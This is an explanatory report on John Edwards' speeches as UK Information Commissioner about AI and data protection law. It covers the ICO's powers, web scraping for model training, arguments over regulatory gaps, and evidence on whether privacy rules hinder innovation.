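# John Edwards' speeches on AI and data protection law

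## Who was John Edwards, and what law was he speaking about?

John Edwards is a New Zealand lawyer who was the UK's Information Commissioner from January 2022 to June 2026. The Commissioner heads the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection (how organisations use information about people) and freedom of information (the public's right to see what public bodies hold). OpenAI launched ChatGPT towards the end of his first year, and from 2023 he regularly spoke about artificial intelligence. He told the companies that build and use it that data protection law already bound them, that privacy and innovation were compatible, and that developers who failed to assess the risks of their products would face enforcement.

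John Edwards was New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, the equivalent of the UK's Information Commissioner, from 2014 to 2021, according to Crowther (2025), in *Information Commissioner Warns Of "Culture Clash" Between Reddit And British Lawmakers*. An event biography titled *John Edwards* records that he had previously advised the New Zealand government on policy and practised law for over 20 years, and that he also chaired what is now the Global Privacy Assembly, the international body of data protection regulators. MPs questioned him as the UK government's preferred candidate for Information Commissioner on 9 September 2021, in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Pre-appointment hearing for Information Commissioner* (2021). He took office on 4 January 2022 for a five-year term.

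Since 1984 the Commissioner had been a "corporation sole", a legal body that consists of one office-holder. The power to fine a company or give it orders therefore belonged to Edwards himself, though his staff did most of the work. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces that arrangement with a board. Edwards introduced himself as the board's chair in his last keynote, *John Edwards speaks at IAPP UK Intensive 2026* (2026), which he gave to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) on 25 February 2026.

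The next day he voluntarily stepped back from his duties during an independent workplace investigation into him, according to a letter from the ICO's chief executive to MPs, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Chief Executive Officer, relating to ICO Governance* (2026). He resigned on 19 June 2026, after the investigation concluded that his behaviour fell short of what the public can expect of an official, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Information Commissioner Resigns After Workplace Investigation*.

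### The rules on personal data

The main law Edwards enforced was the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept after Brexit. The Data Protection Act 2018 supplements it and contains most of the regulator's powers. Parliament amended both in the 2025 Act, so the older text was in force when Edwards gave his 2023 and 2024 speeches.

These rules apply when an organisation "processes" personal data. Processing covers almost anything an organisation might do with the data, from collecting it to deleting it. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, including public information such as a name and job title on a web page.

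A company that copies millions of web pages to train a chatbot is processing personal data, because some of the pages name people. The company decides why and how to use that data, so it is the controller, the organisation that has most of the legal duties. A hosting firm that only stores the pages on the company's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. If a shop puts the chatbot on its own website and passes customers' messages through it, the shop is normally also a controller for those messages.

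Every controller has to follow seven principles. It must:

- use personal data lawfully, fairly and openly;
- collect them for stated purposes and not reuse them for incompatible ones;
- take no more than it needs;
- keep them accurate;
- keep them no longer than necessary;
- keep them secure;
- be able to show that it has done all this, a duty known as accountability.

None of the seven principles mentions a particular technology. Edwards relied on this in *No regulatory wild west* (2024), a speech to a New Scientist summit, where he said that the same principles had applied since the ICO began in 1984.

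"Lawfully" here means that the controller has a lawful basis, one of the grounds listed in Article 6 of the UK GDPR. The best known is consent. The other original grounds are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task and "legitimate interests", and the 2025 Act added another for certain purposes that Parliament has approved in advance. Legitimate interests matter most for AI training, because a developer that gathers text from the whole web can hardly ask everyone in it for consent. In a keynote to the IAPP, *John Edwards speaks at IAPP’s Data Protection Intensive UK* (2024), Edwards gave the ICO's early view that this basis may be valid, but only if the developer passes a three-part test: it has a real purpose, the processing is necessary for that purpose, and people's rights do not outweigh the developer's interest.

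Three further duties apply before a product reaches the public, and Edwards' warnings to AI developers were largely about these. Article 25 requires data protection by design and default, which means the controller must build in safeguards from the start. Edwards called this one of the key aspects of the legislation when he opened the ICO's yearly conference for practitioners (*John Edwards' opening speech at DPPC 2023*, 2023).

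Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The controller must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out how it will address them. The law firm DAC Beachcroft takes the view that using children's data would trigger this duty. In evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), Edwards told MPs, when speaking about live facial recognition, that vendors rushing to market oversell the benefits and play down the risks, so buyers need a meticulous assessment before deploying anything.

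Under Article 36, a controller must consult the regulator before it starts processing the data if the DPIA shows a high risk that it cannot reduce (Boardman, *Snap My AI*). The weakness in this rule is that the controller writes the assessment. A company that underrates a risk will see no reason to consult the regulator, which may first learn of the product when the public does. Articles 35 and 36 were both at issue in the ICO's best-known case on generative AI, about a chatbot on the messaging app Snapchat, which ended with the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024).

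### What the regulator could do

In *John Edwards' opening speech at DPPC 2025* (2025), Edwards listed his office's tools: guidance and advice, talks with companies, audits, warnings, reprimands, fines and criminal prosecutions. The ICO can also demand information from a company it is investigating. Three of its formal powers matter most for AI.

The mildest measure is the reprimand, a formal finding that an organisation broke the law. It carries no fine or binding order. Edwards used reprimands heavily in the public sector, where he cut back on fines. Muncaster notes that some experts called this policy unfair and misguided.

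The Commissioner can issue an enforcement notice, a binding order that requires a company to change a practice, stop using certain data or delete it. The ICO may first send a preliminary notice, as it did to Snap in October 2023, and the company can contest it. An enforcement notice can harm an AI company more than a fine because it may take a product off the market. In *John Edwards speaks at TechUK Digital Ethics Summit 2023* (2023), Edwards reminded the technology industry that fines were not the ICO's only tool and that it could order companies to stop processing information and delete everything they had gathered.

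Fines have two legal ceilings. The higher is £17.5 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. It applies to breaching the seven principles, processing data without a lawful basis, violating people's rights or defying an enforcement notice. The lower is £8.7 million or 2% of turnover, and it applies to breaching Articles 25, 35 and 36. A company with a turnover of £1 billion would risk a fine of up to £40 million for training a model without a lawful basis, but up to £20 million for launching it without a DPIA. Neglecting risk assessment or protection by design, which Edwards kept urging on AI developers, therefore carried the lower maximum fine, unless the neglect also led to a breach of one of the principles.

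These are maximums, and the ICO has wide discretion to set lower fines. The day before the 2023 practitioners' conference, it published draft guidance on when and how it sets a fine, which Edwards told the audience would provide certainty. A company can appeal to a tribunal, which can take years.

### Where Edwards spoke about AI, and to whom

The table below lists his main appearances, including two keynotes that were only partly about the ICO's work on AI. The first, *John Edwards speaks at IAPP's Data Protection Intensive UK 2025* (2025), was mostly about children's data. The second was "Trust as Infrastructure", a speech at TechLaw.Fest, a legal technology conference in Singapore. Thomas and Lee, who interviewed him there, report the title, and Singapore Academy of Law's *Innovation in action* summarises the speech. Two sources cover the June 2025 event in Parliament. *John Edwards speaks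 at ICO's event with the AI APPG in Parliament* (2025) is the speech itself, and APPG AI's *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution?* (2026) is an account by the hosts, a cross-party group of MPs and peers with an interest in AI. The figure for the size of the 2025 practitioners' conference comes from Fabris's *It's a wrap! Highlights from the ICO DPPC 2025* (2025).

| Date | Occasion and audience | Main message on AI |
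|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | Data Protection Practitioners' Conference, held online by the ICO for thousands of practitioners | Organisations need certainty about where they stand, and Edwards promised guidance |
| 25 October 2023 | House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Existing law already covers developers, trainers and users of AI models, Edwards assured the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee |
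| 6 December 2023 | Digital Ethics Summit of techUK, the technology industry's trade body | Edwards warned that 2024 must not be the year people lose trust in AI, and that breaking the law would not pay |
| 28 February 2024 | IAPP, privacy professionals | Generative AI models must comply with the UK GDPR's principles, Edwards said, while the ICO consults on the details |
| 15 May 2024 | New Scientist summit on emerging technologies | Edwards denied that AI is unregulated and told developers to think about data protection at every stage |
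| 12 March 2025 | IAPP, privacy professionals | Edwards named his targets: foundation models, automated decisions in recruitment and government, and police facial recognition |
| 5 June 2025 | Breakfast reception in Parliament for politicians, industry and civil society | AI depends on public trust, and Edwards launched a strategy on AI and biometrics |
| 11 September 2025 | TechLaw.Fest, Singapore, for the legal and technology sectors | "Trust is infrastructure", in the summary of the Singapore Academy of Law |
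| 14 October 2025 | Data Protection Practitioners' Conference, with over 7,000 professionals by Fabris's count | Adapt quickly to new technology and keep people at the centre, Edwards advised |
| 25 February 2026 | IAPP, privacy professionals | Companies must not win the race to market at the cost of privacy, Edwards said, and a regulator must choose its cases |

Five of these ten audiences were data protection professionals. They advise developers or work for them but seldom decide what a company builds, so much of what Edwards said to the AI industry reached its compliance staff first. He came closest to addressing developers at techUK and New Scientist, but even at New Scientist he supposed that many of his listeners worked with developers and that only some might be developers themselves.

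Edwards told the Commons committee that he knew of no case in the UK in which police had detained someone because facial recognition had misidentified them. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, replied that the committee's own evidence had highlighted the problem and that she was "quite flabbergasted". The chair suggested that Edwards write to the committee about it. Less than two years later, Butler co-hosted his reception in Parliament, according to the APPG AI account.

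The table is incomplete. In September 2024, someone asked the ICO for the text of every public speech Edwards had given that year. The ICO replied that it had already published two, the IAPP and New Scientist speeches, and attached others (*IC-333970-D9F3*, 2024). The ICO's *IC-358438-V3L2* (2025) refers to a Times article of 18 November 2024 about his views on enforcement against large technology companies. On 29 April 2025 he returned to the Commons for an inquiry into online content (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*, 2025). Around that time he spoke briefly about training language models to an audience in New Zealand (Biometric Update, *Biometrics, age-appropriate design on the mind of UK Information Commissioner*). Five days before his last keynote, he sat on a panel with Microsoft and a Singaporean regulator to discuss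 whether trust can drive the growth of AI (Digital Watch, *How Trust and Safety Drive Innovation and Sustainable Growth*, 2026).

### Who said "no excuse" and "warning shot"?

Two of the phrases most often linked to this campaign came from Stephen Almond, the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, not Edwards. In an April 2023 blog post, the ICO's *Generative AI* (2023), Almond wrote that there could be "no excuse" for getting the privacy implications of generative AI wrong. He also asked developers eight questions, starting with their lawful basis, their role as controller or processor, and their DPIA. Euronews credited him with the phrase in *'No excuse' for AI developers to get data privacy wrong*. He used it again that June in the ICO's *Don't be blind to AI risks in rush to see opportunity* (2023).

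At techUK in December 2023, Edwards said that there were "no excuses" for failing to protect personal information when using AI, and he meant this for everyone who uses it. The ICO's press release of the same day, *UK Information Commissioner warns against 2024 becoming the year people lose trust* (2023), applied the phrase more narrowly, to "bad actors" who break the law.

The phrase "warning shot" is also Almond's. He applied it to the Snap investigation when the ICO (2024) announced the outcome in May. Edwards had made much the same point in October 2023, when he told MPs that he had publicised the provisional notice to "send the market a message". He used "warning shot" himself in March 2025, but about investigations into how TikTok, Reddit and Imgur use children's data, not about AI developers. The line about trust was his own from the start. He told techUK that 2024 could not be the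 year that consumers lost trust in AI, and repeated it to the IAPP in February 2024 and at New Scientist that May.

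## Does existing data protection law already cover AI, as Edwards said?

Existing data protection law largely covers AI where a system uses personal data. Edwards was right to tell developers that the law bound them, but his claim that there was no gap is harder to defend. Some harms from AI involve no personal data, and the ICO lacked powers that Parliament later gave it. In July 2026 the government was still asking whether the law suited the technology.

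### How the argument runs

Edwards made his case most fully to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 25 October 2023. Data protection law is technology-neutral, so it regulates what an organisation does with personal data, whatever tool it uses. Companies often use personal data to train and run AI models. The law therefore binds everyone in the supply chain, from the developer of a model to the business that deploys a retail product built on it, to the extent that they use personal data. Edwards concluded that there was "in no sense, a regulatory lacuna", or gap in the law.

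Suppose one company trains a language model on web pages, a second adapts it using old customer emails, and a bank uses the result to answer its customers. All three handle personal data, so each has data protection duties for its own part. At techUK in December 2023, Edwards, crediting his colleague Stephen Almond, concluded that the ICO can choose where in the chain to act, and can tackle bias in a model before it spreads to the products built on it.

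The argument also suited government policy. In a white paper of March 2023, ministers declined to create an AI regulator and asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI, without putting those principles into law. Edwards told the committee that they mapped "very closely" to the principles of the UK GDPR. At New Scientist in May 2024, Edwards said that all five track to a data protection principle. The nearest matches are these:

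| White paper principle | Nearest rule in data protection law | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Security | Partial: the rule protects personal data, and an AI system can be unsafe in other ways |
| Transparency and explainability | Openness about the use of personal data | Close |
| Fairness | Fairness | Close |
| Accountability and governance | Accountability | Close |
| Contestability and redress | Individual rights, such as the right to object | Partial: these rights stand apart from the seven principles |

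Edwards overstated the overlap when he said data protection law shared "all five" AI principles. A warehouse robot that injures a worker is unsafe even if nobody's data leaks. And when Edwards listed the shared principles for MPs, he named accountability, transparency, explainability, security, fairness and accuracy, but did not mention contesting a decision or getting redress.

### Scraping the web to train a model

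Web scraping is a good test of the argument, because most developers of generative AI depend on it for training data. Their software copies blogs, forums, product reviews and social media posts. Those pages contain personal data that people posted about themselves, as well as details that others wrote about them or leaked. The ICO examined web scraping in its *Generative AI first call for evidence*, a consultation that closed on 1 March 2024, and revised its view that December in *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*.

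If the scraping breaks another law, such as copyright law, it also fails the lawfulness principle of data protection. The developer also needs a lawful basis, and the ICO considered five of the six that existed in 2024 unlikely to work. The developer has no contract with the people whose data it scrapes and no legal obligation to scrape it. Training a model does not save anyone's life, and a commercial developer has no public task. Consent is hard to rely on because people must be able to withdraw it, and removing one person's data from a finished model may mean retraining it at great cost. The remaining basis is legitimate interests, which requires the developer to pass tests of purpose, necessity and balance.

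Making money from a model is an acceptable purpose. Benefit to society can count too, but the developer has to provide evidence of it. Several respondents argued that all generative AI is innovative and that innovation is good for society, but this did not persuade the ICO. The purpose must also be specific, which is awkward for a general-purpose model because its developer may not know how customers will use it.

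The ICO changed its position on necessity. At first it understood that most generative AI training was possible only with the volume of data that scraping provides. Technology companies agreed. The creative industries replied that developers could license data instead, and the ICO received evidence that some publishers collect personal data directly from people and license it openly. By December the ICO considered the question unsettled. It now expects developers that scrape to explain why they cannot use another source.

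The last step is to weigh the developer's interest against people's rights. Scraping is hard to justify at this step because it is invisible, and people cannot object or ask for a copy of their data if they do not know that a company holds it. The model may also cause harm later, if it invents a damaging claim about a person or helps a criminal write a convincing phishing email. The ICO added financial harm in December, giving the example of a fashion model who loses work to a digital copy.

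How far a developer can prevent such harm depends on how it releases the model. If it runs the model on its own website, it controls every use. If customers reach the model through an API, a connection that lets them send queries without holding a copy, the developer can filter the answers, block some requests and set contract terms. If it gives others a copy of the model, it may have no way of knowing how they use it. The ICO accepted that licence terms could help, provided the developer makes sure users keep to them.

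After reading the responses, the ICO concluded that developers may struggle to pass the balancing test in practice. It had received little evidence of safeguards that reduce the risks of invisible scraping, and it knew of many developers who were not meeting even the basic duty to tell people how their data is used. Web pages also reveal people's health, religion and politics. The law requires developers to meet an extra condition before using such "special category" data, and civil society groups doubted that they ever could. The ICO was still examining that point.

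All this supports Edwards' claim that the developer has legal duties from the moment it starts collecting data. It helps the developer much less in judging whether its model is lawful. The consultation included a warning not to read it as a sign that any particular practice complied.

### Does the law reach the conduct?

Edwards told MPs that data protection law applies to AI "to the extent that personal data is involved". Because of this limit, the law offers little protection against some of the dangers he mentioned at techUK, unless the people responsible also misuse personal data. He cited fears that an AI system might learn to start its own biological laboratory, and that someone might use an open-source model to spread disinformation before an election.

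Earlier on the morning Edwards gave evidence, Melanie Dawes, the chief executive of the communications regulator Ofcom, told MPs about one such gap. She said Ofcom had no general remit over disinformation, including deepfakes (fabricated audio or video), beyond the broadcasters it licenses and a new duty concerning foreign interference in elections. The ICO may have a role when a deepfake shows a real person, because the deepfake uses that person's data. That reason doesn't apply to a fabricated report of an event that names nobody.

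The gap was still there over two years later. At a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing on 4 February (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026), Ofcom's Andrew Breeze told MPs and peers that he knew of no UK organisation that regulates misinformation that is legal but harmful to adults. William Malcolm, the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk and innovation, said his office had the powers to tackle harms from the processing of personal data, but accepted that there were "open questions around foundation models".

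Edwards assured MPs that the framework was sufficient for existing AI applications, but added that nobody knew what the next generation would produce. His caution was sensible. By 2026 the ICO was studying AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and Malcolm told the joint committee that it can be hard to see which company in a supply chain took a decision, or even whether anyone took it in the UK.

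Foreign companies were a further problem for Edwards' claim. The ICO had fined Clearview, an American company that built a facial recognition database from scraped photographs, but a tribunal ruled that the company fell outside UK data protection law. Edwards told techUK that he was seeking permission to appeal. For two years, the best-known case about scraping counted against his view of the law's reach, until the Upper Tribunal largely agreed with the ICO in October 2025.

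### Did the regulator have the powers?

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had recommended that each regulator check whether it needed new powers to apply the white paper's principles. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, asked Edwards whether he had done so. Edwards replied that the ICO had not done a specific gap analysis against the white paper, but had found no gaps in its oversight framework. He said that if it had seen any, it would have asked the government to fill them through the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which was then before Parliament.

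This is weaker than it sounds, because an organisation that has not searched systematically for gaps cannot be very confident that there are none. Edwards was also saying he was satisfied with a bill that would give his office new powers, and that bill lapsed at the 2024 general election. Parliament passed its successor, the Data (Use and Access) Act, in 2025.

Under the 2025 Act, the ICO can require a company to commission and pay for a technical report from an outside expert. It can also compel witnesses to answer questions, which Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights it could not do before. Both powers matter for AI because a company's documents may not reveal how its engineers filtered the training data or tested for bias. Malcolm said that technical reports would help the ICO "look under the hood". In 2023 Edwards could already demand information and carry out audits, but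 he had fewer ways to find out what had happened inside an AI company.

At New Scientist, Edwards rejected the complaint that digital products escape the checks that apply to medicines and aircraft. But a company needs approval before it can sell a new medicine, and the ICO has no equivalent power over AI products. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked the regulators whether any of them could approve or refuse an AI product in advance. Malcolm confirmed that the ICO could not, even where a company has to consult it.

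### Is it clear what compliance requires?

In his February 2024 keynote to privacy professionals, four months after telling MPs that he had found no gaps, Edwards asked how far the current law applied to AI and added, "Are there gaps, and where are they?" He may have asked this to introduce the consultation he went on to describe, and by May he was again saying that there was no regulatory gap. These statements are consistent if "no gap" means that the principles apply to AI, but not if it means that a developer can tell what the principles require.

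Malcolm was more candid in 2026, when he told the joint committee that any new technology exposes "gaps and tensions" in the law. He gave two examples. People can ask an organisation to delete their data, but it may be impossible to remove one person's data from a trained model, so regulators have to decide whether a filter that blocks certain answers is enough. The law also requires controllers to use no more data than they need, but a model trained on less data may be more biased.

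The UK government reached a similar view. Its *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026), a call for evidence open from 15 July to 9 September, listed the parts of data protection law that organisations found hard to apply to AI, including lawful bases, the limits on collecting and reusing data, individual rights, and the division of responsibility between companies in a supply chain. Those are most of the rules that Edwards had said already covered AI. The government asked whether they needed more guidance, targeted changes or "more fundamental reform". In October, the ICO itself found that common training practices make compliance hard.

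### Should the UK have a law specific to AI?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, had argued against the view that the law has no gaps before Edwards gave his evidence. Its *Regulating AI in the UK* (July 2023) found "significant gaps". No regulator comprehensively monitors recruitment, for example, and many regulators can examine a technology only when someone sells or uses it, which makes it hard to reach the company that built the underlying model. The institute wanted regulators to have powers over developers before release. It also proposed mandatory reporting by the makers of foundation models and suggested considering an ombudsman for people harmed by AI.

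The ICO is a partial exception to the point about developers, as the scraping case shows. The institute's criticism is strongest on redress. In the October session of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), its associate director for law and policy, Michael Birtwistle, cited research by the legal agency AWO, which had found that the mechanisms for exercising data rights would not work in most cases for most people, because a claim is expensive and unlikely to succeed. Edwards' argument was about what a regulator could do, and it did little to show how a rejected job applicant who cannot afford a lawyer could get redress.

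Birtwistle complained more broadly that the UK regulates AI "only incidentally and not well". He said that outside safety-related fields such as medicine, very few rules apply to developing, fine-tuning or selling AI. Edwards could answer that data protection law applies to all those activities when they use personal data. But it applies because of the data, and it sets no general standard for how safe or reliable the finished model must be.

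In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights sided with the critics. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), described the legal landscape as "patchy and confused" and complained that powerful developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reported that the committee made 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers and a ban on using AI to infer emotions. Its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee also said that the law does not target those who create AI systems. That is too strong a claim about data protection law, which does bind developers, but it fairly describes who answers for many harms after a system is sold.

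Edwards had answered such proposals in 2023, when he warned MPs of "real risks in regulating for specific technologies, because the landscape changes". The other regulators who gave evidence that day also favoured technology-neutral rules. Ravi Naik, AWO's legal director, described a problem that supports Edwards' position, although he was not defending him. In the July session of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), he explained that there is no agreed definition of AI and that UK statutes define it inconsistently. He said that software that reads printed text was once a textbook example of AI but no longer counts as one.

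That is a good reason to keep detailed technical definitions out of an act of Parliament, but a weaker reason to have no AI act. Birtwistle suggested a framework law, like the one Parliament passed for automated vehicles, under which ministers set up institutions first and let them write and update the standards later. He also wanted basic requirements, such as transparency from the largest companies, that the country will need however the technology develops. Such a law could still become outdated, but a regulator could revise the standards without waiting for a new act.

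### What changed in 2026

Most of the 2025 Act's data protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, and one of them loosened the rules on automated decisions. Previously, an organisation could make a significant decision about someone without human involvement only if a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. An employer that let software reject job applicants on its own had to meet one of those conditions. It can now generally rely on legitimate interests if it tells applicants, lets them challenge the result and offers a human review. Stricter limits remain for special category data.

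Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, told the joint committee that the Act had helped to leave people's protections "decimated", Computer Weekly reported. Malcolm disagreed and pointed to the safeguards that remain. How well those safeguards work depends largely on whether employers notice that the rules apply to them. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) describes ICO research which found that many employers with automated recruitment tools were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that several did not know or admit it. In its draft guidance, the ICO expects a person to review the decision actively before it takes effect. A token sign-off does not count, and employers remain responsible even if they bought the tool from someone else.

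Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the Commissioner to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, including a part on children's data. Edwards had stepped back from his duties by then, so others will write it. Arnold & Porter expects the code to take effect in 2027. Courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, and so will the ICO when it decides on enforcement, which gives it more weight than the guidance Edwards had offered developers. The regulations put no new duties on businesses. Until the code is in place, a developer that scrapes the web still has to judge whether it passes the three-part test and be ready to defend its answer to the ICO.

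## Are privacy and innovation compatible, as Edwards argued?

Companies can usually protect people's data and still develop new products, so Edwards was right in that sense. He also made the bolder claim that protecting data helps the economy grow because people use technology they trust. His evidence for this was thin, and most economic studies of the GDPR have found that the law harmed businesses in some way. By 2025 the ICO itself was proposing to relax some of the rules so that companies could experiment.

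### From trust to growth

At techUK in December 2023, Edwards said that people who do not trust AI are less likely to use it, so society gets less growth and innovation. In May 2024, he told the New Scientist summit that people give more information to open and trustworthy organisations, which lets those organisations innovate more. In June 2025, he told his audience in Parliament that people who trust organisations can "fuel further growth and investment with their data".

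Suppose a bank launches an AI assistant that gives budgeting advice. Customers who trust the bank with their spending records will connect their accounts, and the bank can use what it learns to improve the assistant. If customers suspect that the bank will sell their records, they stay away and the product fails. Customers cannot inspect the bank's systems, so a regulator can help by doing it for them. Edwards told techUK about a real case in which the ICO investigated concerns about algorithms in the benefits system, found no evidence that AI was harming claimants, and published the result partly to build trust.

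Edwards told the same audience that privacy and AI go hand in hand and that "there is no either/or here". He meant this partly as an instruction, because he added that companies could not expect to use AI without considering how to safeguard people's rights. He was gentler at New Scientist, where he said the ICO was moving away from being "the regulator of no" and wanted to tell developers how to do things.

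In February 2024 Edwards acknowledged to the IAPP that privacy and innovation can conflict. He believed that innovation and people's rights could coexist, but said it sometimes took careful consideration "to balance the scales". One of his examples was Serco, which used biometrics (data about people's bodies, such as their faces or fingerprints) to record workers' attendance, and linked the records to their pay. Serco did not clearly offer them another way to clock in, so they had no real choice, and the ICO ordered its leisure business to stop. Edwards could argue that stopping intrusive uses like this protects trust in the technology generally, but other companies would get most of that benefit, while Serco lost a system it wanted.

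### Do people have to trust AI before they use it?

Edwards supported his argument at techUK with a Pew Research survey of Americans. In 2023, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 38% in 2022 and 37% in 2021. He presented this as a fall in trust. But people may worry about AI for reasons unrelated to their data, such as losing their jobs. The figures also do not show whether the people who were worried avoided using AI.

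Use of AI rose along with the concern. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, Edwards told New Scientist. In October 2025 he told practitioners, without naming a source, that more than half of people in the UK had used a chatbot or used one regularly. If the figure is right, chatbots spread while many developers were still failing to tell people how they used scraped data. At the June 2025 reception in Parliament, according to APPG AI, Lord Clement-Jones, who co-chairs the all-party group, called privacy "a precondition for sustainable AI adoption", but people have so far adopted AI without that condition being met.

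Lewis Keating of the consultancy Deloitte told the same reception that only 50% of citizens trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. He concluded, like Edwards, that people who do not trust AI will not use it. The figure cannot show this because it measures only trust. Over half of people have tried a chatbot, but researchers would have to ask the same people about both trust and use to find out whether the users are the ones who trust companies with AI.

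People can also accept a technology while worrying about it. The ICO's *Objective 2*, a chapter of its 2025/26 annual report, describes May 2025 research on facial recognition. The research found that 63% of people were comfortable with the police using it and 54% shared concerns that police use could infringe their right to privacy, so at least 17% must have felt both.

Trust may matter more as AI moves from chatbots to agents. In his June 2025 speech, Edwards contrasted a chatbot that writes a shopping list with an AI agent that uses the customer's ID and payment details to place the order. Someone willing to try the chatbot may well refuse to give the agent those details. But the argument from trust fails where people have no choice, or do not know that they are dealing with AI. The ICO's focus groups suggested that jobseekers do not always know how employers use AI and automation. Applicants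 who don't know about a tool can't respond by applying elsewhere, so they need the law's protection whether or not it helps the economy.

### What did the GDPR do to new products?

The EU's GDPR took effect in May 2018, when the UK was still a member, and economists have since tried to measure its effect on innovation. The starkest result comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%.

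Janßen and colleagues argue that the GDPR raised developers' costs and cut what they could earn from targeted advertising, so fewer apps were worth launching. Developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, so the fall in launches meant fewer successful apps as well as fewer failures. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as launches did. The researchers estimated that in the long run consumers would lose 32% of the value they get from apps. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

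The figure for disappearing apps is doubtful because Google was clearing outdated apps out of its store in 2018, and Apple's store, where the GDPR applied equally, had no comparable drop in its total. The fall in launches is harder to dismiss because launches halved on Apple's store too, though some other change in the app market could account for part of it. The law covered any app that handled EU residents' data, wherever its developer was, so the researchers had no obvious unaffected group for comparison. Their estimate of the loss to consumers also leaves out any benefit from better privacy that people do not notice.

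*The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) found a milder effect among German firms. It used a national innovation survey covering 2011 to 2020 to compare firms whose managers said data protection rules affected their innovation with similar firms whose managers said they did not, before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. The GDPR had no significant effect on total innovation, but it reduced the share of sales from entirely new products by 0.9 percentage points and raised the share from smaller improvements by 1.8. Blind and colleagues think that firms had to reorganise their data, which showed them how to improve existing products but left fewer resources for inventing new ones. Small and young firms accounted for much of the change. The data end in 2020, so they cannot show whether the change lasted, and they predate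 ChatGPT.

*Innovation and the GDPR*, a review of the research published by Martin and von Grafenstein in February 2026, concluded that the law was significantly harming innovation in Europe, although they had expected modest effects at most. On AI, they relied mainly on surveys. In 2024, 52% of companies questioned by the German digital industry association Bitkom said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, while ZEW, a research institute, put the figure at 24% for firms in the information economy. Both figures reflect the opinions of businesses that pay to comply with the law, and the gap between them is a reason for caution. In support of Edwards' position, the review also found that large American financial companies that reorganised their data to comply adopted AI more easily.

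*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the trade-off between regulation and innovation as "largely illusory". It draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who thinks blaming the GDPR for Europe's weakness in innovation is too simple. Bradford may be right, but a law can impose real costs without being the main reason Europe lags behind. Another review, *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, reports that studies have mostly found harm to firms, along with some measurable improvements in privacy. These findings fit Edwards' admission about balancing the scales better than they fit "no either/or".

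### What help did developers get?

Businesses object to data protection law mainly because of its cost and uncertainty. In the survey by Janßen and colleagues, 85% of developers complained of administrative burdens, and 36% said they did not know enough about the details. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that the GDPR sets broad principles that each company has to interpret for its own case. Edwards accepted part of this objection in a letter to ministers dated 16 January 2025, writing that regulatory uncertainty "risks being a barrier" to investment in AI (ICO, 2025).

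His answer was to offer advice through three services:

- **Regulatory Sandbox:** ICO staff work with an organisation on a new product and help it fix data protection problems before launch.
- **Innovation Advice:** the ICO answers a specific question within 10 to 15 working days. A law firm, for example, asked how it could use generative AI to draft replies to clients.
- **AI and Digital Hub:** the ICO and the regulators of communications, financial services and competition gave joint advice, so that the developer of a financial app did not have to approach each one separately.

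The sandbox is small. The ICO says the scheme has helped more than 25 organisations in five years. The hub opened as a pilot in 2024, and Edwards told ministers in his January 2025 letter that it would end that year unless they wanted to pay for more. The ICO says the hub has saved innovators time, but does not say how many it has helped. The four regulators have published anonymised summaries of their advice and are developing a successor to the hub.

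General guidance reaches far more businesses. In his letter to ministers, Edwards said the ICO's online material and business advice helped tens of thousands of businesses a month. The ICO estimates that its support as a whole is worth up to £233 million to businesses over five years, or about £47 million a year. In the same letter, Edwards put the potential value of AI to the UK economy at £47 billion a year, about a thousand times as much.

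In research from July 2025, 74% of organisations that had heard of the ICO agreed that its resources made the law's requirements clear, but only 34% agreed that its work reduced the cost of complying. Edwards could therefore answer the complaint about uncertainty better than the complaint about cost.

### Why did Edwards start talking about growth?

Edwards was already offering help in 2023, when he also threatened to fine companies that profited from breaking the law. Growth became much more prominent after ministers wrote to him on 24 December 2024. They asked for proposals to boost business confidence, improve the investment climate and support growth, according to the law firm Hunton's *UK ICO Sets Out Proposals to Promote Sustainable Economic Growth* (2025).

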